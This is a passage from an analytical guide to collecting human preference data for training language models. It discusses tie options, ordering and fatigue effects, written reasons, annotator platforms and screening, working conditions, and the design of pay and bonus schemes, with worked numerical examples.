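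Survey researchers disagree about whether to offer a "don't know" option. Some think it invites people to skip thinking, while others think that forcing an opinion from someone who has none makes the data worse. Half the annotators in the 2022 tweet experiment had this option, but Eckman and colleagues report that fewer than 3% chose it and that it did not change the overall distribution of labels. They also describe a study in which annotators marking relations between words could flag uncertainty. The annotators used the flag more in some kinds of text, and the trained model also performed worse on those kinds.

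Annotators comparing responses choose a tie option far more often than "don't know". In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, 20% of answers expressed no preference. This may be because answering "don't know" means admitting a failure, while "no preference" is a judgement about two similar responses.

The published figures indicate that these ties carry some information about the responses and were not just a way to avoid choosing. On 22% of pairs, one annotator declared a tie and the other had a preference. If ties made up 20% of all answers, both annotators must have declared a tie on about 9% of pairs. If they had declared ties without regard to the content, both would have declared a tie on only 4%. Still, most of the ties came on pairs where the other annotator had a preference.

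If these annotators had been forced to choose, many of those answers would have been close to coin-flips. In training, a tie can count as half a vote for each response, which has the same average effect as a coin-flip but adds no random error. Lazy ties are also easier to find than lazy choices, because the buyer can count how often each annotator chooses a tie. A tie button is a good idea despite the thin evidence. The students in this study had an hour of training, and annotators paid for each label might use the button more freely.

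There is less reason to ask annotators how much better a response is. More answer options give more information but require more thought, and developers usually discard the strength ratings before training. The same data also give little support for using strength to judge which choices to trust. On 19% of pairs, one annotator chose A and the other chose B. In about two-thirds of these contradictions, at least one annotator had called their choice "much better". If strength were unrelated to reliability, the expected share would be 70%, since 45% of all stated preferences were that strong.

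An emphatic choice was thus hardly more reliable than a slight one. But there were only about 137 such contradictions, and Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined, so two careful people with different standards could have made opposite emphatic choices. Three buttons (A, B and no preference) are probably enough unless a team has a specific use for the strength of each preference.

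### The order of pairs and sides

People judge an item partly by what they saw before it. In the 2022 experiment, annotators labelled the same group of tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after less hateful tweets and 33% of the time after more hateful ones. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* that the previous item affected the next label or rating in three crowdsourced datasets, sometimes in the same direction and sometimes in the opposite one.

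Comparisons should be less vulnerable than ratings to this kind of contrast. An excellent pair may make both responses in the next pair look worse, but that need not change which of them looks better. Previous choices could still matter if an annotator who has just chosen the left-hand response three times in a row feels that the next choice should be the right-hand one. None of these studies tested either possibility on comparisons of model responses.

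Showing each annotator the pairs in a different random order stops such effects from always falling on the same pairs, though it does not remove them. It also spreads the effects of fatigue across the pairs. If 100 people judge the same 200 pairs in the same order, only tired people label the last 50. Random order conflicts with active learning, in which a program chooses the next pair to be the one that would teach the model most. A compromise is to let the program choose a batch and then shuffle it.

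Randomising the sides is just as easy and has a clearer benefit, because a habit of clicking left then adds noise instead of bias. If a team always puts its newer model's response on the right, it cannot tell whether annotators prefer the model or the position. The software should record where each response appeared so that the team can check for position bias. The team can also check by having annotators rate each response separately. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators chose A more often than B, by 43% to 37%, but they had also rated the A responses slightly higher when they saw them individually, so position probably did not cause the difference.

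### Session length and breaks

Survey respondents take more shortcuts as a questionnaire gets longer. As mentioned earlier, annotators flagged fewer tweets as offensive over time, but Beck describes the decline as small. Kern and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that fatigue lowered label quality when people had to go through all 50 tweets a second time.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed annotators for longer. Three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. Their agreement fell from 92 in the first of seven main batches to 60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, though the increase was consistent for only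 two of the students. The researchers interpret the longer runs as a sign of labelling on autopilot.

Runs of this length are not unusual, however. If labels follow one another at random and label $i$ has share $p_i$, the average run is about

$$\frac{1}{1-\sum_i p_i^2}$$

In the final dataset, 43% of the tweets were neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, which gives an average run of 1.6 identical labels. Shares of 60%, 30% and 10% would give 1.9. The runs could therefore have grown because later batches contained more of one kind of tweet, or because a student thought about it and came to favour one label. With only three annotators, there is also little reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere.

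Runs of same-side choices are easier to interpret in comparisons with randomised sides. An attentive annotator will choose left about half the time whatever the content, so runs should average two choices. A steady rise above that indicates clicking by position.

The best predictor of whether the students agreed on a tweet was how far apart in time they labelled it. Agreement was 98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute and 65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Speed did not explain their disagreements. They took about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they didn't, and the biggest fall in agreement came after their pace had levelled off.

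Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time share a context and have similar energy. But three people who reached the same tweet within a minute of each other on 901 occasions were probably working side by side, and could have discussed their answers. The longer gaps also came mostly in later batches, when the students had deadlines and tests. The recommendation to finish each batch within a fixed period is sensible, but the study does not show that it would raise agreement.

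None of these studies varied session length or tested breaks. In the running example, each annotator has 200 comparisons. If each comparison involves two 300-word responses, reading alone takes more than eight hours, which is too long for one sitting. Several short sessions over a few days would limit both fatigue and the time in which an annotator's standards can drift. To find how long its annotators can work consistently, a team can randomize the order of pairs, repeat some comparisons early and late in a session, and check when annotators start to contradict themselves.

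### Written reasons

Asking annotators to explain their choices should make them think, and it gives the buyer reasons to review. Beck cites research in which writing reasons improved labels. When reasons were optional, though, experienced crowdworkers were less likely to spend time on them. Requiring a reason only for some answers creates the incentive problem described above. In another of Beck's experiments, people were less likely to correct an error in a suggested label if they also had to supply the right value.

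The choice-swapping experiment by Wu, described earlier, shows what such reasons can look like. Participants wrote reasons for ten of their 20 choices, including the four that the page had secretly swapped. They failed to report 91% of the swaps (95% range 86% to 94%), and their reasons for those choices were as long as their reasons for unswapped ones and took as long to write. The website blocked pasting, and the reasons passed its checks for English, length and varied wording. Language models sorted the reasons for all 200 swapped choices by content, and people verified the results.

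| What the reason contained | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that this was not the chosen response | 18 | 9% |
| Details of the response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details of the response swapped in | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

The last two groups, which make up more than half, would mislead a buyer who reads such reasons to judge how carefully participants chose. The vague reasons would fit almost any response, and the detailed ones describe a text the participant had rejected.

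The 91% is not an error rate for the choices, since the swap came afterwards. Some participants may also have noticed the swap without reporting it. Nine reported no swaps during the task but described the trick in a questionnaire at the end. Someone could also read two similar responses carefully, prefer one slightly, and be able to defend either.

The table contains some evidence of effort. The page did not show the response that the participant had originally chosen, so anyone who gave details of it must have read it earlier and remembered it. These cases, together with those in which participants spotted the swap, make up 87 of the 200, or 44%. In these cases, participants had read at least the response they chose, though this doesn't show that they had compared it with the other one. The reasons given in the remaining 56% don't show whether participants had read it.

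Wu did not compare people who had to write reasons with people who didn't, so the experiment can't show whether requiring reasons improves choices. It does suggest how to ask for reasons that are harder to invent. Annotators can answer "Why is this response good?" by praising whatever is on the screen. Asking them what one response gets right that the other gets wrong, with both still visible, at least requires a comparison. Wu proposes having annotators state their criteria before they choose, but did not test this.

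If writing a reason for each choice takes 30 seconds, 20,000 choices require about 167 extra hours. Beck suggests collecting reasons in a small trial before the main work, where they can reveal unclear instructions and misunderstood labels. Reasons are useful for this even when they don't reflect how people actually chose, because an invented reason still shows what the annotator thinks "better" is supposed to mean.

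## Choosing annotators and their working conditions

Redesigning the task can make it easier, but annotators' ability and motivation depend largely on whom a team hires and how it treats them.

### Where annotators come from

A team can recruit from an open crowd platform, pay a managed vendor to recruit, train and supervise annotators, or hire specialists, such as lawyers or programmers, for what they know. On crowd platforms such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), workers choose from a list of tasks that shows the pay and expected length of each. Survey researchers also use panels, whose operators invite people who have already signed up. Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* that several suppliers may bid to fill one panel survey, so its respondents can come from quite different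 sources.

The data-quality comparisons below cover crowd platforms and panels, and nearly all measure how people answer questionnaires. They don't show whether managed vendors supply more careful annotators. Expertise doesn't guarantee care, since the practising lawyers in *JudgmentBench* often favoured the longer text.

### Comparisons of online platforms

Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, gave the same survey to about 2,600 people from five sources. They counted respondents as good only if they passed at least four of five attention checks, took at least three minutes, and did not admit to answering carelessly. They also rejected people who wrote nonsense in the comment box or shared an account, internet address or location with another participant.

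| Source | Good respondents | Correlation between two answers to one question | Cost per good respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 68% | 0.87 | $1.90 |
| CloudResearch (MTurk workers, filtered) | 62% | 0.87 | $2.00 |
| Qualtrics panel | 53% | 0.88 | $8.17 |
| Psychology students | 53% | 0.69 | $0 |
| MTurk | 26% | 0.54 | $4.36 |

The figures in the first column are not effort rates. For example, only 53% of MTurk participants had a location that no other participant shared, compared with about 90% on the other paid platforms, which suggests shared or duplicate accounts more than hasty reading. The correlations are more relevant to preference data because they require no answer key. They compare participants' answers to a question about whether the government should invest in green energy with their answers to the same question 21 questions later. CloudResearch recruited from MTurk's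 workers but filtered them first, and its participants were far more consistent than MTurk's. Filtering workers within a pool may therefore matter as much as which pool they come from.

Companies that sell access to participants produced some of the other evidence. *Data Quality of Platforms and Panels for Online Behavioral Research* (Peer, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) ranked Prolific first, and three of the five researchers worked there. CloudResearch objected that the researchers had switched off many of its quality filters, and they added a second study with the filters on. Douglas and colleagues took no money from any of the platforms.

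MTurk's usual filter has since lost its value. It restricts a task to workers whose past work has a high approval rate, and many researchers set the minimum at 95%. Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, tested this filter between May and September 2024. Fewer than 20% of workers answered all five attention checks correctly, with or without the filter. One check was strict, because it accepted only the strongest possible disagreement with the statement that a person diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad. But about 60% of workers failed at least one of the other four.

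The likely reason is that buyers seldom reject work. Cohen and colleagues note that academic researchers usually have to pay everyone who finishes, so careless workers keep high ratings. Ratings earned on comparisons would probably be even less informative, since buyers without an answer key have little ground for rejecting anyone.

MTurk also had a "Masters" group, which Amazon selected by past performance and kept monitoring. At least 90% of its members passed every check. Shimoni and Axelrod asked each question twice in different words, and the two sets of answers had an average correlation of about 0.7 for Masters and 0.11 for unrestricted workers. Removing the unrestricted workers who failed the four easier checks raised their correlation only to 0.16. Hiring Masters cost an extra 5% of the worker's reward, but Shimoni and Axelrod recruited just 161 of them and could not tell how many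 more there were.

TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) reported the platform's closure, so these results are now useful mainly as evidence about ratings. The same rule can also admit very different people on different sites. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) required US residence and an approval rate above 98% on both MTurk and Prolific. About 41% of the 49 MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordination, while none of the 50 Prolific participants did.

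A larger comparison of 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, found that companies with their own panels supplied better data than marketplaces that resell other companies' respondents. Their panels also cost less per good response. Verasight, a survey company that cites the study in its marketing, says that Prolific funded it.

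*Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) is closer to preference data, because its participants judged differences in quality between video clips. The researchers ran each test five times with new participants, using vetted workers on MTurk and screened ones on Prolific. Average scores for individual clips had a correlation of 0.94 between runs, and the two platforms were similarly reproducible. This shows that the averages are stable, but not that each participant was careful, because random answers from some participants would leave the ranking intact. Prolific participants also marked frozen frames down more heavily, so the two groups recorded different preferences even though each group's scores were reproducible.

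Buyers may have to choose between careful respondents and representative ones. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* compared samples totalling 13,053 participants. According to Cohen and colleagues' summary, Prolific and CloudResearch gave better data from less representative people, the Lucid panel gave worse data from more representative people, and MTurk did badly on both measures. Platforms also change quickly. In July 2021 a blogger recommended Prolific to an audience of mostly young women as a way to earn money, and the makeup of its participants shifted. Published rankings can therefore help buyers choose a platform to try, but a small trial on the actual task is a better basis for deciding whether to stay with it.

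### How three projects chose their annotators

The early RLHF projects relied more on their own selection of annotators than on a platform's filters. In an earlier OpenAI project, annotators and researchers had different ideas of what made a good summary. For *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI therefore gave new annotators detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and sent them regular feedback. They also measured agreement throughout the project. Annotators agreed with the researchers about 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

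For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe the screening in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022):

1. Applicants flagged sensitive content in a set of prompts and responses that the researchers had already labelled.
2. They ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
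3. They wrote responses to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
4. They said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the first two parts and a grade of 6 on the third, but treated these as guides and used their judgement to make the final choice. They also hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening, to check whether the finished model pleased people who had not trained it. The unscreened annotators agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened ones did, 77% against 73%. This result gives little support for the test, although the test also assessed other qualities, including tact with sensitive material.

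Anthropic screened annotators less strictly for its 2022 dataset, HH-RLHF. Bai, Jones and colleagues spot-checked crowdworkers' writing instead of testing their labels (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). They expected people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the model to judge its responses better too. They measured the crowdworkers' agreement with the researchers only afterwards. It was 63%, which gives this expectation little support.

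Later public datasets have relied more on specialists. For HelpSteer3-Preference (2025), NVIDIA used specialist annotators on science, programming and multilingual prompts. In *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (2026), survey researchers Celebi, Exley and colleagues recommend recruiting widely for a first study and inviting back only the people who did well in it. This approach suits preference comparisons because the first study can be a paid batch of ordinary work.

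### What a screening test can show

A test shows whether applicants can do the task when they know a job depends on it. It identifies those who cannot follow the instructions or recognise a false claim, and it stops most people who click at random. If the test has 20 comparisons and the pass mark is 15, about the level OpenAI aimed for, someone clicking at random passes 2% of the time.

A hiring test can't show how the same person will work in week six, when the task is familiar and nobody is deciding whether to hire them. Someone who gives the test full attention and later guesses on half of all comparisons passes as often as someone who never guesses. The three students who labelled Setswana tweets agreed almost perfectly in their first batch and much less in their last, so a test at the start would have been a poor guide to their later work. Amazon kept monitoring its Masters, which may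 be part of why they did so well, but it published too little about its methods for anyone to separate the effect of the monitoring from that of the original selection.

A paid trial spread over a week or two is closer to normal working conditions than an hour-long test. It can include repeated comparisons with the order of the responses swapped, and others where the shorter response is clearly better. These checks help identify annotators who choose by position or length, without requiring annotators to share the researchers' taste.

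### The cost of hiring people who agree with you

Agreement with the researchers is a convenient standard, but it measures taste as well as effort. Suppose one group of careful applicants would make the researchers' choice on 80% of comparisons, and an equally careful group with different tastes would do so on 65%. On the 20-comparison test, 80% of the first group would pass, but only 25% of the second. If the groups apply in equal numbers, people with the researchers' tastes would make up 77% of those hired.

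The test also cannot distinguish different tastes from low effort. In the coin-flip model, an applicant who shares the researchers' tastes but guesses on half the comparisons would match them 65% of the time, the same rate as the careful applicant with different tastes. Rejecting both is harmless when annotators judge which summary is accurate, but when they judge which reply is kinder, the dataset will record the preferences of people who resemble the researchers.

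Eckman and colleagues expect selection bias wherever the traits that bring people into labelling also affect their labels. They cite two studies in which models trained on labels from different groups, such as women and men, made different predictions. They also report that 22% of InstructGPT's labellers were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi. Those figures come from a voluntary survey with 19 respondents, so each represents about four people. With so few annotators, replacing a handful can change whose preferences the model learns.

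Hiring by profile is no better. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency among PluriHarms annotators. A study of 100 people can miss small effects, and its measure of inconsistency has the weaknesses described earlier, but it offers no support for choosing annotators by age, education or personality to get careful work. Some crowdworkers also give false answers to demographic questions to protect their privacy. A sample of an annotator's work is a better guide than their stated profile.

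### Working conditions as a cause of low effort

Even a careful annotator has to skim if the time limit is too short. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. More than half of the surveyed workers who get an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that contractors checking answers from Google's Bard chatbot described deadlines as short as three minutes. With a three-minute limit, an annotator who read two 300-word responses would have about 30 seconds left to check the facts and decide.

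Inadequate training was a more common complaint, with 87% in the same survey saying they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Annotators without adequate training are more likely to take shortcuts. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics and unpaid training among workers' problems. Both plausibly encourage shortcuts further, since an annotator who can't tell why a label passed or failed has little reason to take more care, and one who studies the guidelines without pay has a reason to hurry through them.

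Work is also irregular. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. When tasks may run out, workers have reason to finish as many as possible while they last. Workers can also lose access altogether. Amazon gave MTurk's workers little more than a month's notice that the platform would close and, according to TechRepublic, no specific reason. People who expect to lose the work soon have less to gain from a reputation for careful judgement.

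AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, both campaign for better working conditions. Their survey recorded what workers experienced and believed but did not measure label quality, so the claim that poor conditions lead to riskier AI systems is their inference. The buyer can test part of it cheaply by giving randomly chosen annotators twice as long per comparison and checking whether they contradict themselves less often. Whatever the result, it is sensible to base time limits on how long careful people take, pay annotators for training, and explain why a label was rejected.

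### The rater-state hypothesis

Poor conditions might also change what annotators prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people under prolonged strain come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. The strain could come from disturbing prompts in the comparisons or carry over from other work, such as content moderation. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but no data yet. Most of the evidence it cites for psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and little of it concerns people who compare responses.

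If strain affects a share $f$ of the labels and raises the probability of choosing the comforting response by $\delta$ on those labels, the overall probability rises by $f\delta$. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, an even split becomes 53 to 47, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12. This is about a fifth of the gap that the length shortcut produced in the earlier example, but strong optimisation would magnify it too. At β = 0.1, a language model that began with no preference would write the comforting response 77% of the time.

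Adding annotators from the same workplace might not help much. Suppose 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and shared conditions give the judgements within each group a correlation of 0.1. Together they provide only as much information as about 48 unconnected people. Even a perfectly precise estimate would include the 3-point shift. All these values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF annotators.

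Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk derive five predictions. The most direct is that annotators' preference for validating responses grows as they see more distressing material. Only companies with records of individual annotators can check this. Another prediction is that the effect appears in a trained model's replies to people in distress, but hardly at all in its replies to neutral questions. Finding this in a finished model would be weak evidence, because the developer may have deliberately trained it to be warm with distressed users. A company could learn more by randomly assigning some annotators distressing prompts and then giving all annotators the same comparisons. Tiredness alone should make the exposed group less consistent on all the comparisons, whereas the hypothesis predicts a shift towards comforting responses, mainly on emotional prompts.

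## Paying annotators so that effort is worth their while

Even a well-chosen annotator has a financial reason to hurry when paid a fixed sum per comparison. Suppose a careful comparison takes four minutes, a click without reading takes thirty seconds, and each pays one dollar. An annotator then earns $15 an hour by working carefully and $120 by clicking. Paying two dollars doubles both figures, so clicking still earns them eight times as much. To change that, the buyer has to stop paying per comparison or make some of the pay depend on quality.

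Under hourly pay, an annotator who spends thirty seconds on a comparison and idles for the next three and a half minutes earns the same as one who reads for all four. Annotators then have no reason to hurry, but they have no reason to concentrate either, and the buyer can no longer predict what each label will cost. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) describes a car-glass company that switched from hourly pay to pay per installation and saw its workers' performance improve significantly. Bad work is easier to detect there than in annotation, however, because a badly fitted windscreen soon leaks, while a careless comparison may never be noticed.

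### What experiments on pay have found

Most of the relevant experiments took place on MTurk and used tasks with right answers. Mason and Watts found in 2009 that higher pay led people to do more tasks but not to do them better. People who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than people who earned less. Mason and Watts got better work for less money with a quota, which paid people for finishing a whole unit instead of for each item in it. A quota would help little with comparisons, because an annotator can finish a batch just by clicking.

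Early studies of bonuses for good work also found little benefit. As Ho and colleagues recount, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared fourteen incentive schemes and saw little difference in quality, but their performance bonus was only 3 cents on top of 30. Yin and colleagues (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, found that the size of a bonus alone changed neither quality nor effort, but their smallest bonus was four times the base pay and they had no group without a bonus. When the bonus changed between two tasks, however, effort and quality rose or fell with it. A buyer who cuts a bonus halfway through a project should therefore expect worse labels.

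Ho and colleagues explained these results with experiments of their own. They paid 1,000 workers 50 cents each to proofread an article in which they had planted 20 spelling errors. Some workers could earn another dollar by finding 75% of the errors that other workers found, and they found 1.3 more errors on average than workers with no bonus. An unconditional extra dollar worked just as well but cost $1.50 per worker in total, compared with 97 cents for the conditional bonus.

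In another experiment, a five-cent bonus made little or no difference. A target of 25% of the errors worked about as well as one of 75%, but a target of 100% brought no significant improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up. The size of the bonus therefore mattered more than the exact target, as long as the target looked attainable. A very small bonus may even do harm. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students answered fewer IQ questions correctly with a tiny bonus than with none.

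Ho and colleagues also told some workers that finding a single error would guarantee the 50 cents. When no bonus was offered, those workers found 1.5 fewer errors than workers who had no guarantee. This is probably because workers normally fear rejection, so even a fixed payment seems to depend on quality. That fear is probably weaker for comparisons, which buyers seldom have grounds to reject. Telling annotators that there are no wrong answers might weaken it further, though this is a guess based on an experiment about spelling.

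Bonuses improved results when workers had to spot differences between two pictures, but had little or no effect when they transcribed handwriting or heavily accented speech. In the proofreading and picture tasks, workers who took longer did better, and each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more errors found. In the transcription tasks, time made no significant difference. Workers already got 95% of the handwriting right, which left little room for improvement. They got only 75% of the speech right, apparently because they could not make out the rest. The link between time and quality doesn't prove that effort improves results, since slower workers may also be more skilled.

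Comparisons probably include some tasks where more effort improves the answer and some where it doesn't. With more effort, an annotator can uncover a false claim, but someone who can't program still won't know which of two programs is sound, and nobody will gain a preference between two greetings. Ho and colleagues suggest running a small pilot at fixed pay and plotting quality against time. For comparisons, the buyer could measure quality by how often annotators make the same choice when they see a pair again. Annotators who always pick the longer response would make the plot misleading, because they are both fast and consistent.

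There is no direct evidence on how bonuses affect the care people take when comparing responses. In their follow-up paper on golden questions, Liu and colleagues asked 90 people on Prolific to judge nine pairs of responses each, and offered a bonus worth half the base pay for getting two test questions right. They offered everyone the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether it made anyone more careful.

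### How large a bonus would have to be

The usual way to analyse this problem is a principal-agent model, in which one party hires another but can't see how hard they work. In the version by Liu and colleagues, the annotator chooses an effort rate η and the company pays a sum $w$ that depends on a test of $n$ labels. The annotator tries to maximise $G(w) - E(\eta)$, the value of the money minus the cost of the effort. The company tries to maximise $\mu(\eta) - w$, the value of the data minus the pay. The test is noisy, because each checked label passes with probability

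$$\frac{1+c\,\eta}{2}$$

where $c$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how much one checked label reveals about effort. Even pure guesswork passes half the time.

Suppose an annotator has 200 comparisons, ten of which are gold questions, meaning ordinary-looking comparisons whose answers the buyer already knows. A careful annotator gets each gold question right 95% of the time, so $c$ is 0.9. The buyer pays a bonus for getting at least nine of the ten right. Full care takes 700 minutes longer than pure clicking, which comes to $175 if the annotator's time is worth $15 an hour. Care raises the chance of the bonus from 1% to 91%, so the bonus has to be at least $175/0.903, or about $194, to make up for the extra time. The table shows what the annotator can expect from a bonus of that size.

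| Effort rate | Chance of the bonus | Expected bonus | Cost of the extra time | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | $177 | $175 | $2 |
| 0.8 | 58% | $113 | $140 | −$27 |
| 0.5 | 19% | $37 | $87.50 | −$50 |
| 0 | 1% | $2 | $0 | $2 |

The middle rows are the worst choices. An annotator who has already put little effort into many comparisons has little chance of earning the bonus, and would do best to stop reading altogether.

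The $194 applies to someone who cares only about time and money. Such a person would never read anything at a flat dollar per comparison. But published agreement rates are well above 50%, so many annotators evidently put in effort they aren't paid for. They may be conscientious, enjoy the work or worry that their work will be rejected. A smaller bonus may be enough for them, but it will not be enough for the people whose labels do the most damage.

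Hourly pay could make the bonus much smaller, because annotators who clicked without reading would still have to put in the same hours to earn the same pay. If an annotator needs $3 more an hour to concentrate than to idle, full care costs $40 over the 13 hours and 20 minutes, and a bonus of about $44 would cover it. But if annotators can do paid work for someone else in another window while they pretend to read, the saved time is worth $15 an hour again.

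### Drifting towards the pass mark

Checking more labels makes the test more accurate, but it can also let annotators work out how much effort they can skip and still pass. Suppose half of the 200 comparisons were gold questions and the buyer paid a $200 bonus for getting at least 80 of those 100 right. A fully careful annotator would get about 95 right and be almost certain of the bonus. Lowering the effort rate to 0.81 would save $33 of the annotator's time and reduce the expected bonus by only about $5, because the chance of passing would still be 97%. That is the annotator's most profitable choice, so the buyer would get random guesses on about a fifth of the comparisons.

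The buyer can raise the pass mark, but then an annotator who works as hard as the buyer wants is again close enough to it to fail through bad luck. Annotators who dislike risk will want extra pay to put up with this. Liu and colleagues measure the resulting loss against an ideal in which the company could see effort and pay a fixed wage for it. As the number of checked labels $n$ grows, the loss shrinks in proportion to

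$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\log n}} \ \text{ for a pass-or-fail bonus,} \qquad \frac{1}{n} \ \text{ for pay that rises linearly with the score.}$$

Checking 100 labels instead of 10 therefore cuts the loss to about a fifth with a bonus and to a tenth with linear pay. Halving the remaining loss takes about 320 checked labels in total with a bonus and 200 with linear pay. Liu and colleagues also prove that no other payment rule can shrink the loss faster than $1/n$.

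The bonus does worse because annotators adjust to it. If their effort stayed fixed above the pass mark, their chance of failing would fall exponentially as $n$ grew. Instead, they ease off as the test becomes more accurate, so their margin above the pass mark shrinks. Linear pay rewards every correct answer equally, so annotators have no pass mark to ease off towards, and the average score depends less on luck as $n$ grows.

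The result rests on several assumptions:

- Each extra dollar is worth less to the annotator than the one before, which is why they dislike risk.
- Raising effort gets no easier as effort increases.
- Better data are worth more to the company, but with no increasing returns.
- Pay stays within limits, but they are wide enough to reward any level of effort.
- The ideal effort rate is strictly between 0 and 1.
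- Checked labels are independent of one another, and the company knows enough about annotators' preferences to predict how they will respond.

The last assumption is the hardest to meet, since buyers rarely know how burdensome each annotator finds an hour of concentration. The formulas also describe only how the loss shrinks, not its size, so they can't show which scheme is cheaper with ten gold questions.

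In the example, linear pay is impractical. To make full care worth $175 more than clicking, each correct gold answer has to pay about $39. A clicker gets five right by luck and earns $194, while a careful annotator earns $369 for work worth $200. To bring the average down to $200, the buyer would have to charge annotators $169 to take part. Liu and colleagues show that linear pay loses nothing if annotators don't mind risk and payments can take any value, but real payments can't be negative.

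A compromise is to pay only for correct answers beyond the number a clicker would get. At $46 for each correct answer beyond the fifth, and with no base pay, a careful annotator earns $207 on average and a clicker earns $28. This costs about as much in total as the bonus scheme. A careful annotator who gets only eight right still earns $138 instead of losing the whole bonus.

The number of checks a buyer needs also depends on how much each one reveals about effort. Liu and colleagues prefer repeated comparisons to expert checks when tastes differ, and in one set of calculations they assume that attentive annotators repeat their choice 99% of the time. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did so only 68% of the time. If those participants were all fully attentive, $c$ is 0.36, and at an effort rate of 0.8 a buyer would need about twelve times as many repeated comparisons as gold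 questions to keep the loss equally small. The ratio is lower if some of the inconsistency came from inattention, but it suggests that pay based on repeated comparisons would depend heavily on luck.

### Fairness and the threat of removal

For a careful annotator to earn $200 on average under the $194 bonus, the base pay has to be about $23. Nearly nine-tenths of the annotator's average income then depends on ten questions. About 9% of careful annotators will miss the bonus and receive $23 for more than 13 hours of work, or about $1.70 an hour. They can't easily appeal, because no one can tell from a label whether the annotator read carefully.

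Like a hiring test, a bonus based on gold answers penalizes annotators whose tastes differ from the buyer's. A careful annotator who agrees with the gold answers 85% of the time instead of 95% has only a 54% chance of the bonus. This pressures annotators to guess what the buyer would prefer, and those who refuse are more likely to leave. Paying a decent base rate and a smaller, graded bonus would be fairer, but it would also weaken the incentive for people who care only about money.

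Many buyers stop giving work to annotators who fail their checks. The threat of losing the work only deters people who earn more from it than they could elsewhere. In the example, a careful annotator paid a flat dollar per comparison earns exactly what their time is worth elsewhere, so losing the job costs them nothing. By the time the buyer notices a clicker, the clicker has made $175 more than their time was worth.

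The threat of removal deters clicking only if keeping the job is worth as much to the annotator as the $194 bonus. If the work continues indefinitely in batches of 200 comparisons, and annotators are removed only for failing a test, a careful annotator lasts nearly 12 batches on average. Paying $17 more per batch is then enough, so steady work is a far cheaper incentive than a bonus. In the last batch of a project, however, the threat doesn't deter clicking, because the annotator has no future work to lose.

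Removing annotators who fail also makes the test's mistakes more serious. At a failure rate of 9% per batch, 59% of fully careful annotators would lose the job within ten batches. The buyer can reduce this risk by removing only those who fail two batches in a row. A careful annotator has less than a 1% chance of failing any two given batches, while a pure clicker has a 98% chance. Under this rule, each clicker submits one more batch of useless labels, which the buyer can discard.

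### Paying by comparison with other annotators

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that reward people according to how their answers relate to other people's, so it doesn't require known answers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) show in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* why the obvious rule, paying for agreement, can encourage lying.

In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. A good one pleases 85% of its users and a poor one 45%. Someone who dislikes the product will think it is probably poor, but will still put the chance that the next user likes it at 54%. If users are paid for agreeing with the next user, this person can expect to earn more by claiming to have liked it.

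Miller and colleagues propose treating each report as a forecast of the next one. If someone reports disliking the product, the system calculates a 54% chance that the next user will like it. If they report liking it, the chance is 71%. The system then scores the forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the next user's actual report. The person who disliked the product can expect

$$0.54\ln 0.54 + 0.46\ln 0.46 = -0.69$$

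from an honest report, and

$$0.54\ln 0.71 + 0.46\ln 0.29 = -0.75$$

from a false one. Honesty pays better as long as the next user is honest too. The organiser can add a constant to make the payments positive and multiply them to make the difference worth having.

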